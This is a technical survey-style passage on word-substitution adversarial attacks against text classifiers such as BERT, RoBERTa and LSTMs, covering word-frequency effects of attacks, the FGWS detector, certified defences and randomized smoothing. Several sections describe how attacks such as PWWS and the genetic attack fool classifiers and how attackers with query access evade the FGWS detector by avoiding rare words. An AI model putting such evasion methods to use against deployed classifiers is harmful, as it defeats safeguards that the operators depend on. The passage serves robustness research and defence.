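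In one case, Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word in a passage about federal law with "BLANK", and a model still recovered most of the passage. This substitution merges all content words into one, so no one could reverse it from the text alone. The model also correctly named Massachusetts, which nothing in the blanked text could have revealed, so it must have drawn on this passage or similar ones from its training.

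The translations match the subject of the original text better than its details. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 a disguised post asking whether a type of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw, and the model translated it as a question about whether MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When they restored the word "Netherlands", the translation was nearly correct, except that it mentioned beef instead of pork.

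Such errors can reverse the opinion that a sentiment classifier is supposed to detect. In a sports article from the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the subject was an American footballer's contract, helped by the numbers left in the text. But it translated "seven years of relative mediocrity" as "earlier seasons of steady growth".

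## Do real attacks preserve word frequency?

Most attacks on text classifiers replace common words with much rarer ones, so they break the theorem's frequency condition. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues measured this change in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) for four attacks on three sentiment classifiers, which were RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), a convolutional network and an LSTM. For each swap, they took the natural logarithms of the old and new words' counts in the classifier's training data.

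Two of the attacks were the genetic algorithm and PWWS. The other two were simple baselines that choose positions at random and take synonyms from WordNet. One picks any synonym, while the other picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The table gives the results for RoBERTa. Each ratio is e raised to the difference between the logarithms. For the genetic attack on IMDB, the difference is 2.8, so its replacements were typically about 16 times rarer than the words they replaced.

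| Dataset | Attack | Mean log frequency, old words | Mean log frequency, new words | Times rarer | Times rarer, ignoring new words absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 25 |
| IMDB | Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 25 |
| IMDB | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 12 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 7 |
| SST-2 | Random synonym | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 4 |
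| SST-2 | Most damaging synonym | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 4 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 12 | 2 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7 | 2 |

In one IMDB review, PWWS replaced "good", which occurs about 10,000 times in the training data, with "undecomposed", which occurs at most once. It also replaced "check" with the slightly more common "stop", so not every swap lowers the frequency. These two swaps and two others changed RoBERTa's prediction from positive to negative.

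Bao and colleagues' general importance s(w) would change by less than these ratios. If the IMDB training reviews contain about 5.5 million words, a typical PWWS swap raises s from about 0.85 to 0.985. The words PWWS replaces are already uncommon enough to have a high s, so replacing them with rarer words has a limited effect.

### The synonym lists account for most of the drop

Replacing words with random synonyms, a baseline that does not search for errors, lowered word frequency the most. RoBERTa still correctly classified 87.3% of the IMDB reviews altered this way, compared with 41.0% under PWWS, so a large fall in word frequency is not enough to make an attack work.

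The two baselines give the cleanest comparison because they choose positions the same way and differ only in how they choose the synonym. Against RoBERTa, choosing the most damaging synonym produced no extra drop in frequency on either dataset, so the synonym lists account for the whole drop. Against the LSTM on IMDB, the most damaging synonyms were about 120 times rarer than the words they replaced, compared with 60 times for random synonyms. On a log scale, random choice still accounts for about 85% of that drop.

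A likely reason is that most words in the vocabulary are uncommon, as Zipf's law describes, so a synonym picked from a list will usually be rarer than the word it replaces.

### People choose more common words

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compared automated attacks with 170 attempts by 43 trained crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews. The comparison included only altered reviews whose sentiment other crowdworkers judged unchanged. The human attackers' replacements were on average 1.8 times rarer than the original words, compared with 4.5 times for the genetic attack, 7 for BAE and 12 for TextFooler.

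Attacks can thus come fairly close to preserving word frequency on average, but individual swaps can change it substantially. For human swaps, the differences in log frequency had a standard deviation of 3.1, or a factor of about 22. The human attackers needed about 11 queries per successful attack, while one of the automated methods needed 140,000.

For both people and programs, the average drop in word frequency was almost the same in successful and failed attempts. This is further evidence that the drop comes mainly from the available candidates.

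### Rare words and rare word pairs

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the frequency analysis from single words to n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words, with n up to four. They ran six attacks against three kinds of classifier on IMDB and a collection of news stories. For each successful attack, they compared the average training-set count of the n-grams in the original and altered texts.

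| Length of n-gram | Average count fell | Average count rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 91.27% | 7.98% | 0.75% |
| Pairs | 93.51% | 3.92% | 2.58% |
| Three words | 87.29% | 2.17% | 10.55% |
| Four words | 72.56% | 1.21% | 26.24% |

The pattern is strongest for pairs of words. In one film review, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", which is more common in the training data (22 occurrences against 6). But the pairs that "impressed" formed with its neighbours had occurred once and four times in that data, and the pairs formed with "stunning" had never occurred. So an attacker who matches the frequencies of single words may still create unusual combinations.

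These percentages describe whole texts. Because the measure averages raw counts, one swap of a very common word can outweigh several swaps in the other direction.

Lower word frequency seems to make classification harder. Lu and colleagues randomly swapped words in IMDB test reviews to produce one version of each review with lower average word frequency and one with higher. A convolutional network gave the correct label less confidence than usual on the lower-frequency versions, but about the same as usual on the higher-frequency ones.

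They then used frequency to guide adversarial training. The usual method uses gradients to find the synonyms that most increase the classifier's error, and trains on those. Their version favours synonyms that form rare word pairs. Averaged over three classifiers and three attacks, it raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 10.7% to 69.3%, compared with 68.2% for the gradient method. On news stories, it reached 85.5% and the gradient method 86.1%. Training on rare word pairs thus protects a classifier about as well as the gradient method does, at least when the attacker and defender use the same synonym lists.

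### Limiting attacks to equally common words

In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues allowed their attacks to use only equally frequent replacements. This substantially affected the attacks' performance. They reported no figures, but attributed the effect to the smaller number of candidates.

Real attackers do not have to replace words with equally common ones. Limiting them to such swaps may make classifiers considerably safer, but the limit protects a classifier only if the defender can detect or undo all other swaps.

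The n-gram results support the other reading, that the limit excludes most of the attacks that matter. Swaps between equally frequent words cannot change a text's average word frequency, so at most 0.75% of the successful attacks that Lu and colleagues studied could have satisfied the theorem's frequency condition, if the training data served as the source pool. Even the attacks that left frequency unchanged mostly replaced one n-gram absent from the training data with another. A guarantee for equal-frequency swaps would apply to almost none of these attacks, even if it covered predictions.

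The experiment also doesn't show whether frequency itself matters, since any rule that shortens the synonym lists should weaken an attack. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, requiring the old and new words to have similar embeddings cut PWWS's success rate on news stories from 65% to 16%. A better test of the frequency limit would compare it with removing the same number of synonyms at random.

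Excluding some of these attacks matters little because they change the meaning of the text. The same study estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods fail to preserve meaning, though its standard was strict because it counted an attack as valid only if crowdworkers would give every swap at least 5 out of 7. However, frequency is a poor substitute for a check on meaning. An equal-frequency limit would rule out replacing "good" with "undecomposed", but it would also rule out replacing "annoying" with "galling", a reasonable synonym.

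### A detector that looks for rare words

Mozes and colleagues used the frequency drop to build a detector called frequency-guided word substitutions, or FGWS. It works as follows:

- Find every word in the submitted text whose training-set frequency is below a threshold.
- For each one, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and select the most common candidate. Make the replacement if that candidate is more common than the word in the text.
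- Run the classifier on the submitted text and on the new version.
- Flag the text as an attack if confidence in the label of the submitted text falls by more than a set amount.

For example, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa then labelled the phrase negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, and RoBERTa labelled the result positive with 99.9% confidence.

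The detector's F1 score combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Mozes and colleagues calculated the scores below on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts.

| Attack on RoBERTa | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: attacks caught | SST-2: F1 | SST-2: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 86.6% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 61.3% |
| Most damaging synonym | 91.4% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
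| Genetic | 85.4% | 81.5% | 67.7% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 82.3% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Mozes and colleagues tuned the frequency threshold on the attack with the highest score, 91.4%, so the figures for the genetic attack and PWWS better indicate performance on unfamiliar attacks. The results are weaker on SST-2, where the texts are much shorter and the frequency gap is smaller.

FGWS wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDB reviews and 11.4% of unaltered SST-2 texts. In one false alarm, it changed "tony hawk", the skateboarder, to "kevin pitch". Such errors would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If one review in a hundred were a PWWS attack, only about 8% of the IMDB reviews that FGWS flagged would be attacks. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

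### Attacks that get past it

An attacker can evade FGWS without preserving word frequency by avoiding words below the detector's frequency threshold. In one review, the genetic attack replaced "old" with "ancient", which is about 19 times rarer but still occurs about 160 times in the training data. FGWS left the text unchanged, probably because "ancient" was above the threshold. Conversely, swapping one very rare word for an equally rare one would preserve frequency but could still trigger the detector.

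*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) provides the best evidence on deliberate evasion. They let attackers query both the detector and the classifier, a convolutional network that classifies news stories. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the attacked texts, after any correction by the detector.

| Attack | No detector | FGWS, attacker unaware of it | FGWS, attacker can query it |
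|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker could test texts against the detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks switched to more common words. Their own detector replaces words with random synonyms in 25 copies of the text and combines the classifier's outputs. Under the same conditions, it kept accuracy at 83.3% against the genetic attack and 81.4% against PWWS.

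FGWS also does worse against some attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked text a higher suspicion score than a random unaltered one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. With BERT as the classifier, FGWS scored 90.8% against PWWS on IMDB, but 78.4% against a version of TextFooler with tighter limits and 70.9% against BAE. On SST-2, it scored only 60.3% against BAE.

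Yoo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the detector's reliance on rare words. This may not be the whole explanation for BAE. In the comparison with human attackers, BAE's replacements were rarer on average than the genetic attack's, and they were also the least similar in meaning to the original words. If an attack replaces a word with an unrelated one, looking up synonyms of the new word is unlikely to lead back to the original.

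Attacks that aim for a more confident wrong label can be easier for FGWS to detect. When Yoo and colleagues made PWWS keep substituting words after the label changed, the detector's AUC on IMDB rose by 1.4 points for BERT and 1.7 for RoBERTa.

None of these experiments tests FGWS against attacks that replace words only with equally common ones, a case Mozes and colleagues also left open. But the results show that the looser restriction of avoiding rare words is probably enough to remove most of the detector's protection.

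### Detectors that do not count words

Newer detectors look for other signs of tampering. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model pre-trained to spot replaced words. It masks the five most suspicious words and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes by more than about 0.3. Against BAE, its AUC was about 98% on each of three datasets, compared with 70% to 72% for FGWS.

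Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, or GPS, measures how unstable the classifier's internal representation of a text is. As Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, describe it, the method has three steps:

- Rank the words by how strongly the classifier's error responds to small changes in their embeddings.
- Mask each of the top 20 words in turn and measure how far the representation of the whole text moves.
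- Give the importance and sensitivity of each word to a biLSTM, which decides whether the text is an attack.

Masking a word moved the representation about 1.9 times as far in attacked texts as in unaltered ones. The ratio was nearly as high for randomly chosen words, but ranking the words by importance made detection more accurate. GPS correctly classified 86% to 92% of texts in tests with TextFooler, depending on the dataset and classifier, and 76% to 87% with BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from a language model.

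GPS requires access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples of attacks for training. It can also perform worse on unfamiliar attacks. When trained on an attack that alters characters, it had an F1 score of 94.3% on that attack but 64.9% on BERT-Attack. GPS does not use word counts, so matching word frequencies would not directly hide an attack from it, but Tuck and Verma did not test such an attack.

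## Guarantees over synonym sets: merging words and bounding the output

The simplest way to protect a prediction from synonym swaps is to give all interchangeable words the same code. An encoder E replaces each word with its code before the text reaches the classifier. If E(w̃) = E(w) for every word w and every allowed replacement w̃, then every text in the perturbation set B(x) has the same encoding as x, so the classifier gives it the same label.

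This proof works for any classifier because it doesn't depend on the network behind the encoder. It also means that certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, since a text that the classifier labels correctly keeps that label under every allowed substitution.

The mapping is many-to-one, whereas Bao and colleagues' theorem requires a bijection. Merging words can break their guarantee, but an encoder merges the same words in the training texts and the test text. The encoder's guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker changes only the test text and replaces a word in some places but not others. However, the classifier can no longer distinguish between words that share a code.

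### How chains of synonyms merge opposites

Merging words loses many distinctions because near-synonyms do not fall into separate groups. If "good" may become "decent" and "decent" may become "passable", all three words need the same code, even if the attacker may not turn "good" into "passable". A few more links can give "bad" the same code as "good".

Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, in which each word had at most eight allowed neighbours. One class contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbours. Jia and colleagues rejected the method because it would lose too much information.

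The loss is smaller than those four words suggest. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that a classifier that merged all linked synonyms labelled 71.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, with or without an attack. In the same paper's tests, an ordinary LSTM reached 88.5% on unaltered reviews. Guessing would give about 50%. The merged classifier presumably relied on words outside the giant class, most of which have no listed synonyms.

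### Stopping the chains early

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, proposed an encoder that merges fewer words. Their Synonym Encoding Method, or SEM, goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word that has no code yet, it does the following:

- Find up to ten synonyms within a set distance in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart.
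- If any of them already has a code, copy the code of the closest one. Otherwise, use the word itself as a new code.
- Give the same code to all the word's synonyms that still lack one.

SEM never changes a word's code once it has assigned it, which keeps some chains of synonyms from merging completely. Suppose "good", "decent", "passable" and "poor" form a chain in which only adjacent words are synonyms, and "good" and "poor" are the most common. SEM makes "good" a code and assigns it to "decent" as well, then makes "poor" another code and assigns it to "passable". "Good" and "poor" therefore stay apart, whereas full merging would have put all four words together.

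In the same example, SEM gives the synonyms "decent" and "passable" different codes, so an attacker who swaps them changes the classifier's input. The proof therefore no longer covers every text in the perturbation set, and Wang and colleagues report only results against attacks.

SEM lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 92.3% to 89.5%, but kept it at 89.3% under each of three attacks. Ordinary BERT scored between 24.5% and 40.7% under the same attacks. When Wang and colleagues processed the words in shuffled order rather than in order of frequency, SEM was much less robust to attacks, though its accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed.

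### Counting the codes an attacker can reach

A partial merger can still give a guarantee if one can check every encoding an attacker could produce. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does this for typos. The attacker may make one small spelling change inside each word, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, but must keep the word's first and last letters. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule.

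Typos link words into chains, as synonyms do. "Aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "abet", and "abet" shares a typo with "about". Full merging would therefore give "at" and "about" the same code, although no single misspelling could come from both.

Jones and colleagues balanced two aims. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few different codes, and fidelity is high when words keep codes of their own. Both measures give more weight to common words:

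Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · (number of codes that w and its typos can have)

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of w, v(w) is its one-hot vector, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the one-hot vectors of all words with the same code. The algorithm starts with a separate code for every word, repeatedly makes the merger that most improves a weighted sum of the two measures, and stops when no merger improves the sum.

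Merging two words with frequencies p and q lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q). If each word makes up 1% of a corpus, fidelity falls by 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, it falls by only about 0.0002. The algorithm therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones and to keep common words apart. For example, it can keep "at" and "about" separate, even if typos of the rare word "abet" then map to several codes.

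Most texts then have only a few possible encodings, so a program can run the classifier on all of them and compute the exact robust accuracy rather than a lower bound. On short film reviews, the attacker had an average of 10⁹⁷ possible versions, but 66% of the reviews had only one possible encoding. Averaged over six language tasks, BERT with this encoder had a robust accuracy of 71.3% and an ordinary accuracy of 76.1%. BERT alone scored 86.2% on unaltered texts and 6.6% under an attack that searched only a tiny fraction of the typos.

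Jones and colleagues say that the framework extends easily to synonyms, but they did not test it on them. Long reviews could be a problem because the number of encodings to check doubles with each word that has two possible codes. Thirteen such words give 8,192 encodings, and 20 give more than a million. Jones and colleagues counted any text with more than 10,000 encodings as a success for the attacker, but only 0.009% of their examples exceeded that limit.

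### When the attacker has another synonym list

These guarantees cover only the replacements the defender used to build the encoder. Suppose the defender's list does not connect "good" with "solid", and the encoder gives "solid" the same code as "hard". An attacker whose dictionary offers "solid" for "good" can then change the encoding, and possibly the label. Adding the attacker's synonyms to the defender's list would restore the proof but also lengthen the chains and merge more words.

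In practice, attackers and defenders often use different synonym lists. Most certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which Bouri and Saoud (2025) call unrealistic in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*.

In their tests, a convolutional network with SEM was 62.2% accurate on IMDB under the PWWS attack with WordNet synonyms. Wang and colleagues had measured 71.1% when PWWS used embedding neighbours instead. The change of synonyms may not explain the whole drop, because accuracy under the genetic attack, which uses embedding neighbours, was also about eight points lower in the later study.

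### Putting a box around the embeddings

Another approach lets the classifier distinguish synonyms and calculates how much swapping them could change its output. Interval bound propagation does this by computing a lower and an upper bound on every value in the network. Jia and colleagues extended the method from computer vision to word substitutions.

The first bounds come from the embeddings. For position i in the text and entry j of the embedding, they are

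ℓᵢⱼ = the smallest e(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = the largest e(w)ⱼ, over all words w in S(x,i)

Together these intervals form the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words. The method then calculates an interval for each later number from the intervals of the numbers that feed into it:

- **Linear layer.** For an output a·z + b, the interval has its centre at ½a·(ℓ + u) + b and extends ½|a|·(u − ℓ) to each side, where |a| contains the absolute values of the weights.
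- **Increasing function,** such as the sigmoid. Apply the function to both ends of the interval.
- **Softmax.** The share of item c is greatest when its own input is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, which gives exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), with the sum over the other items. The lower bound swaps the roles of ℓ and u.
- **Product of two numbers.** Multiply each end of one interval by each end of the other, and take the smallest and largest of the four results.

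If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, no text in the perturbation set can change the label. The intervals cover every combination of swaps, so one pass through the network can certify a review with 10³¹ variants.

The last two rules deal with attention. Suppose a text has two words, and the softmax input is between 0 and 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The first word's attention score then lies between 0.50 and 0.73. If an entry of its embedding lies between −1 and 1, the product of the score and that entry lies between −0.73 and 0.73. Unlike Bao and colleagues' theorem, interval bounds limit the combined effect of changes to both the attention scores and the embeddings.

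### Why the bounds are loose

The box contains many points that are not the embedding of any allowed word, and the bounds have to hold for those points too. For example, suppose two interchangeable words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier scores a word by adding the two entries of its embedding. Both words then score 1.

The smallest box around them runs from 0 to 1 in each direction. It also contains (0, 0), which scores 0, and (1, 1), which scores 2. The rule for linear layers gives a centre of 1 and a distance of 1 to each side, so the output interval runs from 0 to 2. If the classifier calls a text positive when the score is above 0.5, every real substitution leaves the label positive, but the interval cannot prove this because it includes scores below 0.5.

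More dimensions can make this worse. If 300 words have embeddings that each contain a 1 in a different position and 0 elsewhere, and all weights are 1, every word still scores 1, but the interval runs from 0 to 300. The bounds can also get looser from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues suggest this is one reason LSTMs, which apply many operations in sequence, are harder to certify.

Dong and colleagues used a tighter shape, the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all the embeddings. In the two-word example, it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where every point scores 1. They used the hull to find damaging inputs during training, not to calculate a certificate. Their LSTM scored 79.0% on IMDB under the genetic attack, higher than any network that Jia and colleagues trained, but that figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

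### Training a network that is easy to certify

Jia and colleagues made the bounds tighter by including them in training. The usual aim is to minimise the loss, a measure of the error on the training texts. They minimised

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss for any allowed text)

with κ rising to 0.8 in the IMDB experiments. This rewards a network both for being right under substitutions and for having bounds tight enough to prove it.

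Jia and colleagues passed each word's embedding through an extra learned layer before drawing the box. In the two-word example, such a layer could add the two entries together, so both words would become the number 1 and the box would shrink to a point. Without the extra layer, or with the box drawn before it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy.

They also started with boxes of zero width and gradually enlarged them. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by about five points for the convolutional network and about 22 points for a simpler network that averages the embeddings.

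A network trained this way could base its predictions on words that the attacker may not change. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by deleting every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from which substitutes could come. But at least 24,389 words in that vocabulary had no neighbours, so the network could still rely on those.

### Results on film reviews

The IMDB results date from 2019 and come from small networks. The table also includes the figures for merged synonyms and the LSTM's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered reviews) from Dong and colleagues.

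| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary training | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional network, trained on the bound | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, trained on the bound | 76.8% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| All linked synonyms merged | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

Training on the bound lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by eight points. Part of the drop comes from underfitting, since the network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly. Making the network deeper or wider did not help.

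The convolutional network's certified accuracy is only about three points higher than the merged classifier's, though its clean accuracy is almost ten points higher. The LSTM's certified accuracy is eight points lower than the merged classifier's. Merging words therefore seems a stronger baseline than its treatment of "good" and "bad" suggests, at least for film reviews.

The few successful attacks on the robust convolutional network were mostly on reviews it had classified with low confidence. Its confidence in the correct label had been above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% of the successful attacks on the ordinary network. Attacks on the robust network either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas attacks on the ordinary network often succeeded by changing many words.

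Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. But certified training took two to four times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training.

Attention did not prevent certification in small models. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of the test examples for a network with attention and 72.7% for one without.

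### An attack from outside the certified set

Dong and colleagues also tested the robust convolutional network against PWWS, and its accuracy fell to 69.5%. This is below the certified accuracy of 74.2%. An attack that stays within the perturbation set should not be able to push accuracy below the certified figure, unless the gap comes from differences between the two samples of 1,000 reviews.

The attack probably went outside the set. Jia and colleagues' certificates cover only replacements that pass a language-model filter, which rejects words that make the surrounding text much less probable. Dong and colleagues used the same synonym lists but did not apply the filter to PWWS. The proof was correct, but without the filter the certified figure was no longer a lower bound.

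### Measuring a safe distance

Another approach uses the maximal safe radius, which *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines as the distance, in the classifier's embedding space, from a text to the nearest point with a different label. Substituting any word close enough to the original therefore leaves the label unchanged, whether or not that word appears in a synonym list.

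Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so they bounded it from both sides. For the upper bound, they searched for substitutions that change the label, since the safe radius can't be larger than the distance to any of them. In one news story, replacing "U.S." with "China" changed the label from science and technology to world news.

For the lower bound, they enclosed each activation function between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Lines can represent how two quantities change together. For example, if z lies between 0 and 1, plain intervals put z − z between −1 and 1, while linear expressions cancel to exactly 0. The region around the text still includes points that match no word, so this bound can also be loose.

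For some IMDB reviews, the lower bound was larger than the whole embedding space, so replacing any single word with any other word, related or not, could not change the label. This guarantee against one-word attacks is strong, but it was obtained for a convolutional network with a simple embedding trained for the task, on reviews cut to at most 100 words. Robustness generally declined as the number of embedding dimensions increased.

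*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) instead measures the radius by the number of changed words. It checks every allowed replacement of one word, then every combination of two, and so on. If no combination of up to p replacements changes the label, the text is safe against any attack that replaces at most p words with words from the chosen lists. The first label change found gives the exact minimum number of replacements an attack needs. If the user stops the program early, the guarantee still holds up to the largest number of replacements fully checked.

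The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can work with any architecture. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A text with 100 replaceable words and eight synonyms for each has 800 variants with one change, 316,800 with two and about 83 million with three. Guarantees against one or two changes are therefore practical, and they matter because a single swap is often enough to change the prediction. Longer attacks soon take too much computation to rule out this way.

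### Bounding the derivatives

More recent work limits how sensitive a network is to its input. Bouri and Saoud define a Growth Bound Matrix, or GBM, for a function F from input vectors to output vectors. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input j, ignoring its sign, at every possible input:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ

If a substitution changes the input by δ, the output can then change by at most

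|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|

In the two-word example, the derivatives are both 1, and replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes each entry by 1. The bound therefore allows the score to change by up to 2, so it could lie anywhere from −1 to 3. This range is even looser than the box's interval from 0 to 2, and the score does not actually change.

During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the entries of M to the loss as a penalty. For a bidirectional LSTM, a pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds with this penalty, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

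But a small M does not by itself prove that a network is robust. In their convolutional network, M covers the layer that extracts features from the text, and a further layer turns those features into class scores. Halving all the features and doubling the last layer's weights would halve M but leave every prediction unchanged. A certificate would have to extend the bound to the class scores and compare it with the gap between the classes' scores for each text.

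*S-GBT*, a paper from June 2026, adds a limit on curvature. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, define a Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T, whose entries bound the second derivatives in the same way:

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ

The bound on the change in the output becomes

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

For any given network, this bound is never tighter than the GBM bound, because it is the GBM bound plus a non-negative term. The abstract nevertheless describes the resulting certificates as tighter. Penalising T could still help by producing a different network with a smaller M or wider gaps between the classes.

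The proof passes through a better inequality, which uses the actual gradient at x in place of the worst-case matrix M:

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ |∇Fᵢ(x)·δ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

In the two-word example, the gradient is (1, 1), δ is (−1, 1) and the second derivatives are zero, so this inequality correctly gives no change. The final statement loses that precision by replacing the gradient with M. The better inequality also requires a smooth function, and the convolutional network in the experiments isn't smooth, because its gradient jumps whenever a different position in the text supplies the largest feature value.

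For LSTMs, Bouri and colleagues calculate T only for the last step in each reading direction. A guarantee for the whole text would also have to bound how much the effect of an earlier substitution can grow before it reaches that step.

### What the reported accuracies measure

Both papers use the phrase "certified robust accuracy" for accuracy under attack. Bouri and Saoud's 84.3% on IMDB is the accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches many combinations of word swaps. PSO takes its candidate words from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by units of meaning. The 84.3% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a lower bound.

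S-GBT's corresponding accuracy under PSO is 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, but this counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so it labelled about 57% of all texts correctly under attack.

S-GBT's main table lists these figures beside the published GBM results, which Bouri and Saoud obtained on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. They do not mention choosing only correctly classified texts. The last column below estimates S-GBT's accuracy on all texts by multiplying its two accuracies.

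| Dataset and network | GBM: clean | GBM: under PSO, as reported | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT: under PSO, correctly classified texts only | S-GBT: under PSO, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

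If the GBM figures cover all texts, GBM did better than S-GBT in all four cases, and the 23.4-point gain reported for S-GBT on Yahoo becomes a loss of about ten points. If they cover only correctly classified texts, GBM's accuracy on all Yahoo texts with the convolutional network would be about 49%, and S-GBT would be ahead. Either way, these numbers do not measure how many texts either method can certify.

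### Transformers

BERT and today's language models are transformers, which are much harder to bound than the networks above. In 2020, Jones and colleagues described the bounds from certified training as vacuous for BERT, meaning too wide to prove anything. They noted that bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and that BERT's activation functions do not always increase with their input, which complicates the calculation. BERT also splits many words into pieces, so a replacement may have a different number of pieces from the original, in which case the two versions of the text no longer line up position by position.

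Wang and colleagues likewise left interval bounds out of their BERT experiments. They cited Shi and colleagues, who found in a 2020 paper on verifying transformers that large pre-trained models were too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

Several high scores for BERT come from attacks alone, so they are not certificates. With GBM, BERT correctly classified 90.6% of a sample of IMDB reviews under the TextFooler attack, and with Dong and colleagues' training it scored 70.2% under the genetic attack.

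The guarantees that extend to transformers do not require computing bounds through the network's layers. Full merging works with BERT because a word and its substitute give the transformer the same input, and Jones and colleagues' encodings gave exact robust accuracies for BERT against typos. One can also check every combination of one or two swaps on any model that can be queried often enough. Another method classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a guarantee from the votes.

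## Guarantees from voting over randomly altered texts

A voting classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier and outputs the most common label. If an attacker changes the text only slightly, the original and the attacked version tend to produce the same random copies, so the two votes can't differ much. Researchers first developed this method, called randomized smoothing, mainly for images. The proof needs only the labels of the copies, so it also works for BERT and other transformers, for which interval bounds are usually too loose.

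### Replacing words at random

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted the approach to synonym swaps. It gives every word a neighbour set, which contains the word itself and others linked to it by synonymy. To make a random copy of a text, it replaces each word with a member of that word's neighbour set, chosen uniformly at random. The vote share of the label c, written g(x,c), is the probability that the ordinary classifier gives that label to a random copy of the text x.

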